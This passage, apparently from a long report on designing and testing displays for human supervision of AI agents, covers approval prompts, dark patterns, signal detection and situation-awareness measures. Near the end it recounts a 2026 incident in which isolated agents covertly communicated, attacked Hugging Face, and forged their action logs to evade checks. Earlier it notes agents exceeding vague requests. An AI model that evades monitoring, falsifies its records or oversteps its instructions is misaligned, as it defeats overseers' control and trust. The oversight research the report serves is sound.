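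The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most supervisors. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous command.

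The result also covers only hits (dangerous requests that testers refused), not how often they refused ordinary requests. If they refused ordinary requests about as often as real users do (3%) throughout the session, d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, would be about 0.9 early on and 0.2 after 50 requests. If they had also stopped refusing ordinary requests by then, the fall in hits would mostly reflect a growing readiness to click "Yes". The cause matters because a prominent "No" can counter that readiness, but only better information can help people see which command is dangerous.

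Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Some web pages that an agent visits use dark patterns, which are designs that mislead users. For example, a shop may pre-tick a box that agrees to share the customer's data, or bury an important condition in a long text. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent.

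Supervisors watched recorded video. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Doing nothing therefore counted as approval, whereas agent C stays stopped if nobody answers.

People with the agent avoided the trick more often than people alone on ten of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, but its table doesn't support that. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for individual websites are very uncertain.

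Some of the success of people overseeing the agent was due to the agent itself. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator on its own, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People overseeing it succeeded at least 91% of the time on those 11 websites. The other five websites are more informative about human approval.

| Trick | People alone | People overseeing the agent |
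|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

Oversight helped people avoid the trick on four of the five websites, but on three of the five they still avoided it no more than half the time. Much of the benefit came from caution, because people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them, and so escaped a trick they had not recognised. They were slightly less likely to report noticing anything manipulative when overseeing the agent (34%) than when working alone (41%). Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, including one who said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

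When the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, people almost always examined what it was doing. But they often didn't know what it had checked, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why it had made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend that the agent include in its request what it inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. Agent C's request would include whether it had looked for a backup.

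### Stating a reason before approving

More information helps only if the supervisor uses it. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking her a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor their judgement. For example, a supervisor could note which of the old search tests are still needed before she reads that agent C considers them redundant.

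Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals on people approving agents' actions, and they acknowledge initial evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Giving a reason can also become a habit, and by the twentieth request the supervisor may be typing "looks fine" without thinking. A question that requires her to look something up, such as "which new test covers archived orders?", would be harder to answer that way.

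Research on reliance gives some support to making people think first. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own work on different forms of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers instead of supporting people's own deliberation were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article includes no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its strength.

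Agent C's "this is safe" is a direct answer. If 50 similar verdicts have been right, the supervisor has good reason to expect the next one to be right, which makes her less likely to notice when one is wrong. A request that gave her the facts and left the verdict to her might keep her in practice at judging safety, though it would take longer.

The agent's wording poses another risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count approvals as successes when training agents, the agents may learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. Anthropic found a related problem with its automatic check, which performed worse when it was given the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. The company therefore gives the check only the user's messages and the agent's commands. A supervisor needs more information than that, but software can supply many of the facts without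 relying on the agent's account.

### Two requests for the same deletion

A better version of agent C's request might look like this:

> **Permanently delete 14 search test files?**
>
> No new test covers archived orders, which 2 of these files test. There is no backup.
>
> You asked for new search tests. You did not ask to delete anything.
>
> **[Keep the files]** [Move them to a folder for 30 days] [More options]

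The supervisor can delete permanently under "More options", but first has to say what will test archived orders from now on. Software fills in the facts by comparing the two sets of tests and checking for a backup. The evidence for these changes varies a good deal.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A layout used only for irreversible actions | Vance and colleagues found that changing designs slowed habituation; nobody tested a reserved layout |
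| The consequence in plain words instead of a command | Felt and colleagues found a small gain in understanding and almost none in behaviour |
| Facts from software instead of "this is safe" | Spatola on direct answers; the automatic check that did worse with the agent's explanations |
| What the user asked for | Anthropic's record of agents exceeding vague requests |
| The safe choice as the prominent button | The large change in behaviour that Felt and colleagues measured |
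| A way to undo the action | Mitchell and colleagues recommend offering alternatives; no experiment |
| A question before permanent deletion | Their proposal for stated reasons; no experiment on approvals |

The line about what the user asked for helps with a common mistake, in which an agent does more than the user agreed to. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared copy, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. On 52 real cases in which agents had gone too far, the automatic check missed 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The supervisor can judge this better because she knows what she meant.

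The better request has about 40 words above its buttons, which take ten seconds to read at four words a second. Someone who decides in two seconds will read little beyond the heading. This is a reason to state the consequence in the heading and to make the prominent button safe for such people. The 30-day folder may help more than any of the wording, because it lets the supervisor recover from a hasty click.

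### When extra friction is worth it

Every additional second spent on a request keeps an agent waiting and takes attention from the other five. A rough estimate of what a question is worth is

time saved per request = chance of harm × increase in the chance of catching it × time lost if the harm occurs.

Asking for a reason can be worthwhile for one request and wasteful for another. Suppose one deletion request in 500 is harmful, asking for a reason raises the chance of catching it from 15% to 40%, and rebuilding the files would take 40 hours. The question then saves an average of 72 seconds per request, so it is worthwhile if it takes 20 seconds. For a command whose worst result takes ten minutes to fix, the same question saves only 0.3 seconds. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a stated reason improves the chance of catching a harmful action.

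The formula leaves out fatigue. If each of 100 daily requests came with a 20-second question, the supervisor would spend 33 minutes a day answering them, and her answers would probably get worse. She might also get annoyed enough to switch the requests off, which could leave her with less protection than a simple yes-or-no box. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

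The most promising approach is therefore to request approval much less often and require more of the supervisor when it matters. Rules or an automatic check could handle routine commands, so that she is asked only about the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The supervisor would see fewer approval boxes and have less opportunity to become habituated to them. But she would depend on the check to recognise serious actions, and she would never see a dangerous command that it allowed.

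## Testing a display with the people who will use it

The suggested designs for the six agents combine findings from students, pilots, doctors and app users. The team that builds the panel has to test whether the result works for the people who will supervise these agents. Suppose the team has two versions. Format A is a table, and format B shows the same facts as icons with short labels.

### Start from one decision

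The team should test the panel with questions that have a right answer, such as "Should I pause agent D now?", rather than "Is the panel clear?", to which no answer is wrong. It should first write down the decision the panel serves, the actions open to the supervisor, and the right action in each test case. Someone other than the panel's designers should write the answers, so that the test doesn't favour the designers' choices, as the tests in the intensive-care experiments may have done.

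The team then has to keep the content the same in both formats, which is easiest if software draws both from the same stored record. To check this, the team can have a few people search each format for the faults with no time limit. If they find a fault in the table but never in the icons, the icons leave out information needed to find it.

The participants should be people who do the job. For *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) recruited 12 air traffic control instructors, fully qualified controllers who averaged almost 19 years on the job. Each handled simulated traffic in five half-hour scenarios. Students would have been easier to find but would not have known which aircraft to worry about. If newly hired supervisors will also use the display, the test should include some of them too.

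### Plant faults among normal cases

A team that plants errors in a test can count how many go unnoticed. It can't do that with real faults, which may also take months to occur. Durso and colleagues planted errors in a study of air traffic controllers. In two of the scenarios, staff playing the pilots repeated instructions wrongly or didn't fly as the controller had told them to, and in one, an assistant entered wrong data. An expert helped choose errors of the kinds most often involved in real incidents. No error came in the first or last two minutes of a scenario, or within a minute of another error. The controllers noticed 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% with the assistant.

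The researchers planted five errors in each scenario but had to drop one from each because of timing problems, so preparing spares is sensible. Four errors per scenario are also too few to show who is good at noticing them. Controllers who did well alone did not tend to do well with the assistant (correlation −0.18).

The team could plant faults among the six agents, such as agent D copying records into the wrong table or agent B editing a file outside its task. The team also needs sound cases that look slightly suspicious, such as agent F deleting a draft because the supervisor told it to. If every sound case is obviously sound, nobody will raise a false alarm with either format, and the team can't learn whether one format leads to more false alarms.

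An even mix of faulty and sound cases gives the most information for a given number of judgements, although faults are much rarer in real work. Participants should not know the mix. If each person uses both formats, half the participants should start with one and half with the other, and each set of cases should appear equally often in each format.

### What to record

For every case, the team should record whether the person flagged it, how long that took, how confident they were, and what they did about it.

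A test should score flagging a fault separately from intervening correctly. Suppose agent D starts copying records into the wrong table at 10:07. A supervisor who flags D and pauses it within a minute scores a hit and a correct intervention. If she flags D but pauses B by mistake, she still scores a hit, but D keeps copying records into the wrong table.

Average detection times can mislead because researchers usually calculate them only from the faults that people found. Suppose people using the table find three faults, after 10, 20 and 60 seconds, for an average of 30 seconds. People using the icons find the two easy faults equally fast but miss the hard one, so their average is 15 seconds. The icons look twice as fast only because their average leaves out the hard fault. The share of faults that people flag within a deadline is a safer measure. With a deadline of 30 seconds, both groups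 flag two of the three faults. With a deadline of two minutes, people using the table flag all three, while people using the icons still flag two.

It helps to record how confident participants are in each judgement, because the gap between their confidence in right and wrong judgements can shrink while accuracy stays the same, as it did with the combined Magentic-UI design.

### Telling faults from sound actions

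Suppose the supervisors produce these results. The last column is d′, the z value for hits minus the z value for false alarms.

| Format | Hits | False alarms | z (hits) | z (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 |

People using format B catch more faults than people using format A but are slightly worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones. In a test with 20 faulty and 20 sound cases, they would flag two more faulty cases, but also four more sound ones.

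A team most worried about missed faults might still prefer format B for its 90% catch rate. But signal detection theory predicts that if people using format A became equally ready to object, with false alarms at 40%, they would catch about 92% of the faults. The team could therefore keep the table and ask supervisors to flag anything doubtful. The prediction assumes that people can become readier to object without judging any worse, which the team would have to test.

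Perfect scores cause a problem because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. A common correction adds half a hit and one case, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. Researchers apply the same correction to false alarms, and they correct everyone's scores, not only the perfect ones.

### How many judgements the test needs

Small tests miss real differences. Suppose people detect 70% of faults with one format and 80% with the other, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power). It also accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The number of independent judgements for each format is

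(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting smaller differences takes far more judgements. To tell 75% from 80%, the team would need nearly 1,100 per format.

These must all be judgements of faulty cases, because only a faulty case can produce a hit. If half the cases are faulty, the team needs another 290 judgements of sound cases per format. Even then, the difference in d′ between the two invented formats (0.15) would have a margin of error of about ±0.34, so the team couldn't say which format was better.

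The number rises again when each person gives several judgements, because a careful person tends to be careful on every case. If different people use each format, the team should multiply the 290 by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of faulty cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten faulty cases each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The team then needs about 550 judgements from 55 people per format, whereas 29 people would be enough if the judgements were independent. Having everyone use both formats usually reduces the number of people, since the team can compare each person's results with the same person's results in the other format.

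The choice of faults also matters. In the experiment with silent defects, success varied so widely between tasks that a tester would learn little about other faults from 290 judgements of the same two.

Few companies can test a display with 110 supervisors. A test with a dozen people can still expose serious problems, but it can't establish that a format is slightly better. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 judgements of wrong answers per display. With that many judgements, an improvement must be about as large as a rise from 54% to 88% for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

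### Hiding the screen or leaving it on

A supervisor may miss a fault because she didn't see that agent D had changed tables, or because she saw the change but didn't realise that it mattered. Hits and misses don't show which happened, but two methods of measuring situation awareness can help to find out.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the task at unpredictable moments and hide the display. The supervisor then answers questions such as which agents are waiting, why agent E is waiting, and whose work its upgrade could affect. The researchers compare her answers with the true state at the freeze. The questions should vary, because someone asked the same question at every freeze will start to memorise the answer.

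With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the supervisor answers questions while the task continues and the display stays visible. She first gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she can. The time she takes to accept indicates how busy she is, and the time she then takes to answer indicates how well she knows the situation or where to look. Durso and colleagues telephoned their controllers, who took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 to answer the question.

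Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two methods across many earlier studies. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had expected, such as one between two displays, in 94% of studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, explain that the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes and enough participants. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. However, Endsley developed SAGAT. Also, a difference that researchers expect is not always real, so some of the studies that found no difference may have been right.

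Moens and colleagues drew on 14 systematic reviews and recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. The reviews differ on whether SAGAT disturbs people's work. Some report that SAGAT's freezes may alter performance and awareness. In one review, however, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT had a harmful effect, while 6 of 15 found that SPAM made performance or workload worse. People can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the team may measure their awareness mostly in quiet moments.

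### When looking it up is good enough

SAGAT hides the display, so the supervisor has to answer from memory, which suits some facts and not others. Suppose the question is which package agent E wants to install. A supervisor who hasn't memorised the name but knows it is in the fifth row could read it in two seconds, but she scores nothing with the panel hidden. Similarly, Durso and colleagues say that a controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign but has to know where to find it. They also note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them.

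*A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations* (Chiappe, Strybel and Vu, 2015) argues that operators understand a situation by combining what they have in their heads with what is on their displays. If so, a method that removes the display also removes part of the understanding it is meant to measure. In one experiment on the two methods, making displays harder to consult worsened answers about specific aircraft more than it worsened answers about the general situation, as one would expect if people remember the overall picture and rely on the screen for details.

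Some evidence suggests that SAGAT is not merely a memory test. Moens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. People with better working memory therefore don't seem to have a general advantage. But people taking the test still have to remember the particular situation, so a display that lets them work without remembering it could lower their scores while making their work easier.

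The team can choose how to test each fact by considering where the supervisor will be when she needs it. She may have to explain in the corridor that agent D is copying customer records, so the team can hide the panel and ask her what agent D is doing. The exact wording of agent C's request will be on the screen when she decides, so it is better to measure how quickly and accurately she finds it. The team can ask her what will happen next with the panel either hidden or visible, because the answer may not be on it.

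Questions about the present and the future also need separate scores. Among the 12 controllers, those who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly had fewer control actions left to perform at the end of the scenario, while those who did better on the present had more. The four controllers who did well only on the present had 24 actions left on average, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. These groups are too small to prove much, but a combined score would have hidden the pattern.

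Awareness scores cannot replace the test with planted faults, because a format that raises the scores without helping people catch more faults has not yet made supervision safer. In the study by Durso and colleagues, neither SAGAT nor SPAM predicted how many errors a controller would detect when working alone. That study had only twelve people and four errors, so it could easily have missed a real connection. But *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

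### Preference and performance

People often prefer a display that makes them perform worse, so asking supervisors which format they like can't replace testing, though it is much cheaper. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes this pattern in a series of studies for the US Navy. Naval displays traditionally mark ships and aircraft with abstract symbols, and designers had begun to replace these with miniature three-dimensional models. Users preferred the models and expected to do better with them, but in tests of naming, memorising and searching, they consistently identified the symbols better.

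The models were harder to identify than the symbols, which their designers had made easy to tell apart, because real aircraft look alike and so do faithful pictures of them. A realistic picture also has to show several things through the same shape, so an aircraft flying level towards the south-east can look much like one descending towards the east.

Smallman and St. John call the users' mistake naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace it to the feeling that seeing is easy, accurate and complete, when people actually take in only a small part of a scene and fill in the rest without noticing. People also misjudge distances. Constant feedback from movement keeps their estimates accurate within arm's reach, but further away they increasingly underestimate distances and get no such feedback to correct them.

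Supervisors don't get the same kind of feedback. Someone who misses a planted fault has an uneventful session and may well conclude that the display worked. Her opinion is based on what she noticed, so it doesn't account for the faults she missed.

Many participants predicted that instant replay would help them, and so did many of the researchers' colleagues in human factors. But people with the replay tool did worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while they watched the old ones. The equivalent for the six agents would be a wall of live browser windows, which would impress visitors but might be hard to supervise from. A later article, *Naïve Realism* (2011), reports that in numerous evaluations, increasing realism often impaired performance.

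Smallman and St. John mostly review their own work on maps of ships and aircraft, and the change table that beat instant replay was their own tool. Naive realism can't explain every mistaken preference. Text is no more realistic than a graph, yet people solving verbal puzzles with Graphionale preferred text and accepted more wrong reasoning when it was shown as text.

Opinions are still worth collecting, because supervisors may avoid or switch off a display they hate. They may also have good reasons for wanting a realistic display, such as the fear that designers will remove something they need. If a supervisor says she misses the raw log, the team can ask which fault she expects to find in it and plant that fault in a test. A display can also be both popular and effective. Smallman and St. John report that simplified drawings, which combined features of the symbols and the realistic models,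 did extremely well on both performance and preference.

Self-ratings of awareness have much the same weakness as preferences. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no reliable correlation between these ratings and answers to SAGAT or SPAM questions. The ratings may reflect confidence and workload instead.

### Results that should stop a display

The team should decide before the test which results would stop it from adopting the new format. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result if everybody likes the display. There is no published standard for AI agent displays, but each of these results would be a good reason not to adopt the format.

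| Result with the new format | Why it should stop adoption |
|---|---|
| Hits rise, but d′ falls | People object more often without judging better |
| Average hits rise, but people miss more of the faults that nobody can undo | Catching ten typing errors doesn't make up for lost customer records |
| People flag faults but pause the wrong agent, or act too late | The fault does its damage anyway |
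| People are faster but miss more faults | They are probably skipping evidence |
| People become more confident in wrong judgements | The team loses a signal for sending doubtful cases to a second reviewer |
| With the panel hidden, people can't say which agent can alter customer records or how to stop it | They can't respond if the panel freezes |

The team can often repair the format and test it again, ideally with new people. The cases should also be new, because people who have seen the old ones will recognise the faults.

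An inconclusive result can also be a reason to wait. Suppose people catch 232 of 290 faults (80%) with both the old format and the new one. The difference is zero, but its margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points even if all the judgements were independent. If the team had decided to accept a loss of at most 3 points, it would have to keep the old format until it had tested more cases.

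## Judging whether findings from everyday interfaces apply to high-stakes supervision

Even a careful test of the six-agent panel leaves out much of the real job. Half of the test cases are faulty, the test lasts an hour or two, and no customer records are lost when a participant makes a mistake. Most of the experiments behind the panel's design resemble the job even less, since they tested students, puzzles or app permissions.

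A finding from everyday interfaces may not hold in high-stakes supervision because the two settings can differ in seven ways: how rare faults are, how long the supervisor must keep watch, how expert she is, how much else she has to do, how much time she has to act, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the system can produce misleading output. Researchers know a good deal about the effects of rarity but very little about those of misleading output.

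### Rare faults

People often miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that there was no tool when tools were rare. In a later experiment with simulated airport X-rays, people missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

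When targets are rare, people find fewer of those present, but they also raise fewer false alarms, so much of the change seems to be in how willing they are to report a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

The best evidence on professionals comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists, so that cancers made up only about 1% of the cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

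| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed at work, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory. A change in how readily radiologists flagged cases doesn't fully explain the misses at work. The laboratory figures give a d′ of about 1.8, and someone with that ability who flagged 20% of healthy cases would miss about 17% of the cancers, not the 30% missed at work. The radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases at work. But the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, and only one radiologist read each case at work, so the figures are too rough to settle this.

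When people supervise agents, the rarity of each type of fault may matter as much as the rarity of faults overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who catches failed tests every day may still miss the one time agent D drops a column from the customer records.

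### How often a flag is right

Rarity also changes how much a flag is worth. If p is the share of actions that are faulty,

share of flags that are right = (p × hit rate) ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose a supervisor flags 85% of faulty actions and 15% of sound ones, and reviews 1,000 actions.

| Faults among 1,000 actions | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Unflagged actions that are faulty |
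|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 148.5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 85% | 15% |
| 900 | 765 | 15 | 98% | 61% |

With ten faults, about 17 flags are wrong for each correct one. Whoever investigates the flags will soon expect the next one to be wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the supervisor could flag at most about 0.9% of the sound actions.

With 900 faults, nearly every flag is right, but most of the actions she doesn't flag are faulty, so it would be a mistake to trust them.

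The table assumes that she behaves the same way however common the faults are, but the search experiments contradict this. She would probably flag fewer items, faulty or not, if there were ten faults, and more if there were 900. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of a baggage-search experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of the bags contained a target.

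In most experiments on checking AI systems' work, faults were far more common than a supervisor is likely to find them, ranging from a third of the cases in the Graphionale puzzles to nine in ten in the mathematics experiment. The results can show which display did better under those conditions, but they can't predict how many faults a supervisor will catch when one action in 100 is faulty.

### Long watches

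Long watches and rare faults usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which people watched simulated security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were only two threats and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were reportedly blatant, such as somebody brandishing a knife. The watch was equally long in both cases, so the vigilance decrement alone can't explain the difference.

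Mind wandering may connect the two. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of supervisors, shorter monitoring periods should help. If supervisors are instead less ready to object because they have learned to expect nothing, they need more experience of finding problems.

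Whether a finding applies also depends on whether supervisors are watching live or reviewing finished work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older vigilance experiments used signals that came and went, whereas a medical image stays until the expert moves on. Watching six running agents is more like a vigilance experiment, while reading an action record is more like examining an X-ray. People miss rare targets in both situations, but extra time can help only while the evidence is still visible.

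### Planting faults in ordinary work

Planting faults can give supervisors more experience of them, but researchers have had limited success with this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, was the only one that worked, and it also increased false alarms. The unsuccessful attempts included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together.

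*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, reports that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers scattered known targets among the ordinary trials and gave feedback. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real target. Planting risky deletions might therefore do little to help a supervisor notice that an agent has edited a file outside its task.

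Planting faults can also fail. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the method did no better than having two people read each case. It also takes time, because the supervisor has to review the planted faults as well as the real actions. Raising the share of faults from 1% to 10% would require adding 100 planted faults to every 1,000 real actions.

### Expertise and the cost of a mistake

Professionals can have the same weakness as laboratory volunteers. The radiologists at the hospital had between five and 30 years of experience but still missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained screeners miss rare targets too.

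Experts have knowledge that students lack. An experienced database engineer knows that changing a column's type can corrupt records months later, and no display can give a student that judgement in an hour. Experts may therefore do better than students with any format, and gain less from one that explains what they already know. The evidence on rare targets shows that expertise doesn't remove the problem, but not that experts and novices would benefit equally from a new display.

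High stakes don't remove the problem either. The radiologists missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory, even though Evans and colleagues note that they should have been more motivated at work, where they believed every X-ray belonged to a real patient. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over this response, so a searcher can't overcome it by telling herself the search is important.

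*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had more influence. Praising supervisors for catching irreversible errors might modestly improve detection, though laboratory rewards are a weak substitute for the fear of losing a customer's records.

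### Workload and time to act

Experiments on displays usually give people a manageable amount to look at, but in July 2026 a group of AI agents produced far more than anybody could read. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

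*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of about one every six seconds. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

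Simply enlarging the six-agent panel would not work for 1,200 agents. With four values per agent, it would show 4,800 values, and checking each one once would take 40 minutes at half a second per value. Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or almost five working weeks.

There was also little time to act. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, about three days after that first message. Several weeks later, the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and still had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents.

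At this scale, supervisors need a measure of the whole group rather than a better display of each agent. The agents should not have been communicating, so even a few messages were a warning. But a simple message counter would have missed them because the agents wrote them as entries in the package store. A count of unusual entries might have worked, and a graph would have shown it rising. This suggestion relies on hindsight, since somebody would have had to think of counting the entries beforehand.

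A little extra time on a single decision can help if the supervisor can use it to take back a mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. When people can correct their last answer, they catch some of these slips. The 30-day folder for agent C's deleted tests gives a supervisor that chance. It won't help her with a fault she examined carefully and failed to recognise, or with an action that nobody can undo.

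### Output that misleads

Agent supervision differs from almost all of the search and memory experiments because an agent can change what its supervisor sees. In radiology, for example, a tumour does not change its appearance to avoid detection.

The agents in the July incident wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their action records for cheating. They extensively researched how to alter those records and developed a way to run a different command from the one they appeared to run. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such substitutions. All the cases that they found were small tests that were easy to spot. They found no agent that had successfully altered its record afterwards, but could not rule out that some had.

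The usual advice to trust the record over the agent's own account is weaker when the agent can influence the record, because a screenshot or command in it is then no longer independent evidence. For agent D, it would be safer for the database itself to log each change somewhere D cannot write. Changing the display format would not help, because a table, a diagram and a replay would all show the same false command.

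Summaries were another source of error. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this for the investigators did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lie in either summary, but were not confident they would have detected one.

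The summarising agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Together the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. Software that condenses agents' work for a supervisor needs to be tested with planted faults, just as the supervisor does.

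### The case for carrying findings over

A critic could argue that these conditions are too strict. Becoming a supervisor doesn't expand a person's memory or attention. Students looking for tools, radiologists looking for cancer, airport screeners looking for weapons and drivers looking for hazards all miss rare targets. A limit that appears in all these settings probably also affects people supervising AI agents. Designers also can't wait for perfect evidence, because supervisors are already using displays.

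This is a strong reason to take limits seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how large they will be. Making targets rare increased misses in both studies, by an amount that depended on the task and the people. Misses roughly quadrupled in the experiment with tools and rose to about two and a half times as many among the radiologists.

The case for applying everyday findings to supervision is even weaker when the finding is that a particular format helps. People bring their limits on memory and attention to any job, but a format's benefit also depends on the task, the content and the display it replaces. In tests by the same researchers using the same software, graphs of reasoning helped with verbal puzzles but did harm with visual ones. It makes sense to assume that a well-established limit applies to supervisors until a test shows otherwise, but to test a format's benefit before assuming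 that it applies to them.

### Icons for agent status

"Icons are remembered better than words, so use icons for agent status" sounds like one step, but it contains at least four.

| Step | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| People remember symbols they have seen better than words | Supported, with a modest advantage, mostly in students who saw each item once |
| People remember which agent a symbol belonged to | A guess, since the symbol experiments did not test it |
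| Supervisors need to remember the status | Usually false while the panel is visible |
| Remembering the status leads to better action | A guess |

The second step is the weakest of those a team could test with few resources. The team could show the same six statuses as icons or as short words, in the same positions, to people who already supervise agents. They would use each version for several ordinary shifts, so that the statuses changed while they had other work to attend to. During SAGAT freezes, the team would ask which agents were waiting for permission. If people didn't name the right agents more often with icons, the argument from memory would fail, even if they remembered seeing the icons.

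Icons might still be better for another reason, such as being quicker to find. Testing that would require a separate study that keeps the panel visible and counts the faults people flag in time.

### Graphs for safety review

The claim that "graphs of reasoning help people catch errors, so use them for safety review" rests on more relevant evidence, but its conclusion goes further beyond that evidence.

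| Step | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Graphs help people reject faulty reasoning | Supported for hard verbal puzzles, in one experiment that separated format from content |
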